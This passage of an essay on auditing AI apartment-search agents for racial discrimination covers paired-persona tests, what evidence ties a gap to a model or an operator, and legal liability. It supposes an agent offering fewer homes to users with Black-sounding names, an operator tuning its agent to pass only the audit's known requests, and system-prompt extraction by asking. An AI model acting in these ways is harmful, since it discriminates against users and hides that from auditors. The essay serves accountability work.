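If an AI agent emails a landlord or holds a hotel room for a persona that doesn't exist, the auditor has still deceived someone, and the audit may not even be testing that person's conduct. Cost used to limit such deception, but a program could send a small landlord a thousand false enquiries in a day. Auditors can avoid the problem by stopping the agent before it contacts anyone or books anything, or by using a test shop.

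Newsday wrote to all 93 real estate agents it had tested. Where its experts had found unequal treatment, it offered the agents and their companies the recordings and a chance to respond. An AI auditor should do the same with transcripts, after the last test and before publication. An operator told earlier could correct its AI agent's responses to only the requests used in the audit.

### From a measured gap to responsibility

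Suppose an audit shows that an apartment agent offers 12% fewer suitable homes to users with Black-sounding names. If the auditor assigned the names at random and ran identical-persona controls, the names caused the gap. The audit doesn't show which part of the system responded to the names, or whether anyone at the company wanted that result.

The model may have learned the pattern in training. The operator may have told the agent to concentrate on customers who are likely to pass a credit check, or a partner's website may have ranked its listings differently for the two users. The responsible company could be a different one in each case. Different claims therefore need different evidence:

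| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent treats the two personas differently | Paired tests with identical-persona controls |
| One component causes the gap | Tests that change only that component, or logs from inside the system |
| The operator's instructions cause it | The system prompt, and the same tests with the instruction removed |
| The operator knew | Internal test results, complaints or a warning from an auditor |
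| The operator intended it | Messages or design documents that state the aim |

An outsider can make some progress on the second row by comparing apartment agents that two companies have built on the same model. If both agents show the gap, the model is the likely source. If only one does, that company's instructions, tools or partners are a more likely source.

An outsider usually needs the operator's records for the last three rows. Outsiders can occasionally extract a system prompt by asking the model for it, but part of the answer may be made up. A court or regulator can demand the actual prompt, along with the logs and the results of the operator's own tests. A published audit is therefore often most useful for getting someone with those powers to investigate, as happened on Long Island.

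Some legal claims don't require intent. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It did not have to ask why the chatbot had made the mistake, because the answer was false and the passenger had relied on it. An incomplete list of apartments is harder to challenge on this ground, since each apartment listed may be real and correctly described.

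Even a disparate-impact claim cannot rest on a gap in outcomes alone. The Supreme Court said in 2015 that a plaintiff must also point to a policy of the defendant that causes the gap. For an AI agent, that policy might be an instruction, a choice of model or a ranking rule, and an outside auditor may have no way to identify it.

An auditor without access to the records can still establish that the company knew about a gap. The auditor sends the company the transcripts and the method, gives it time to act, and then repeats the audit with new requests, so that a fix limited to the old ones won't pass. If the gap is still there, the company can no longer say it was unaware.
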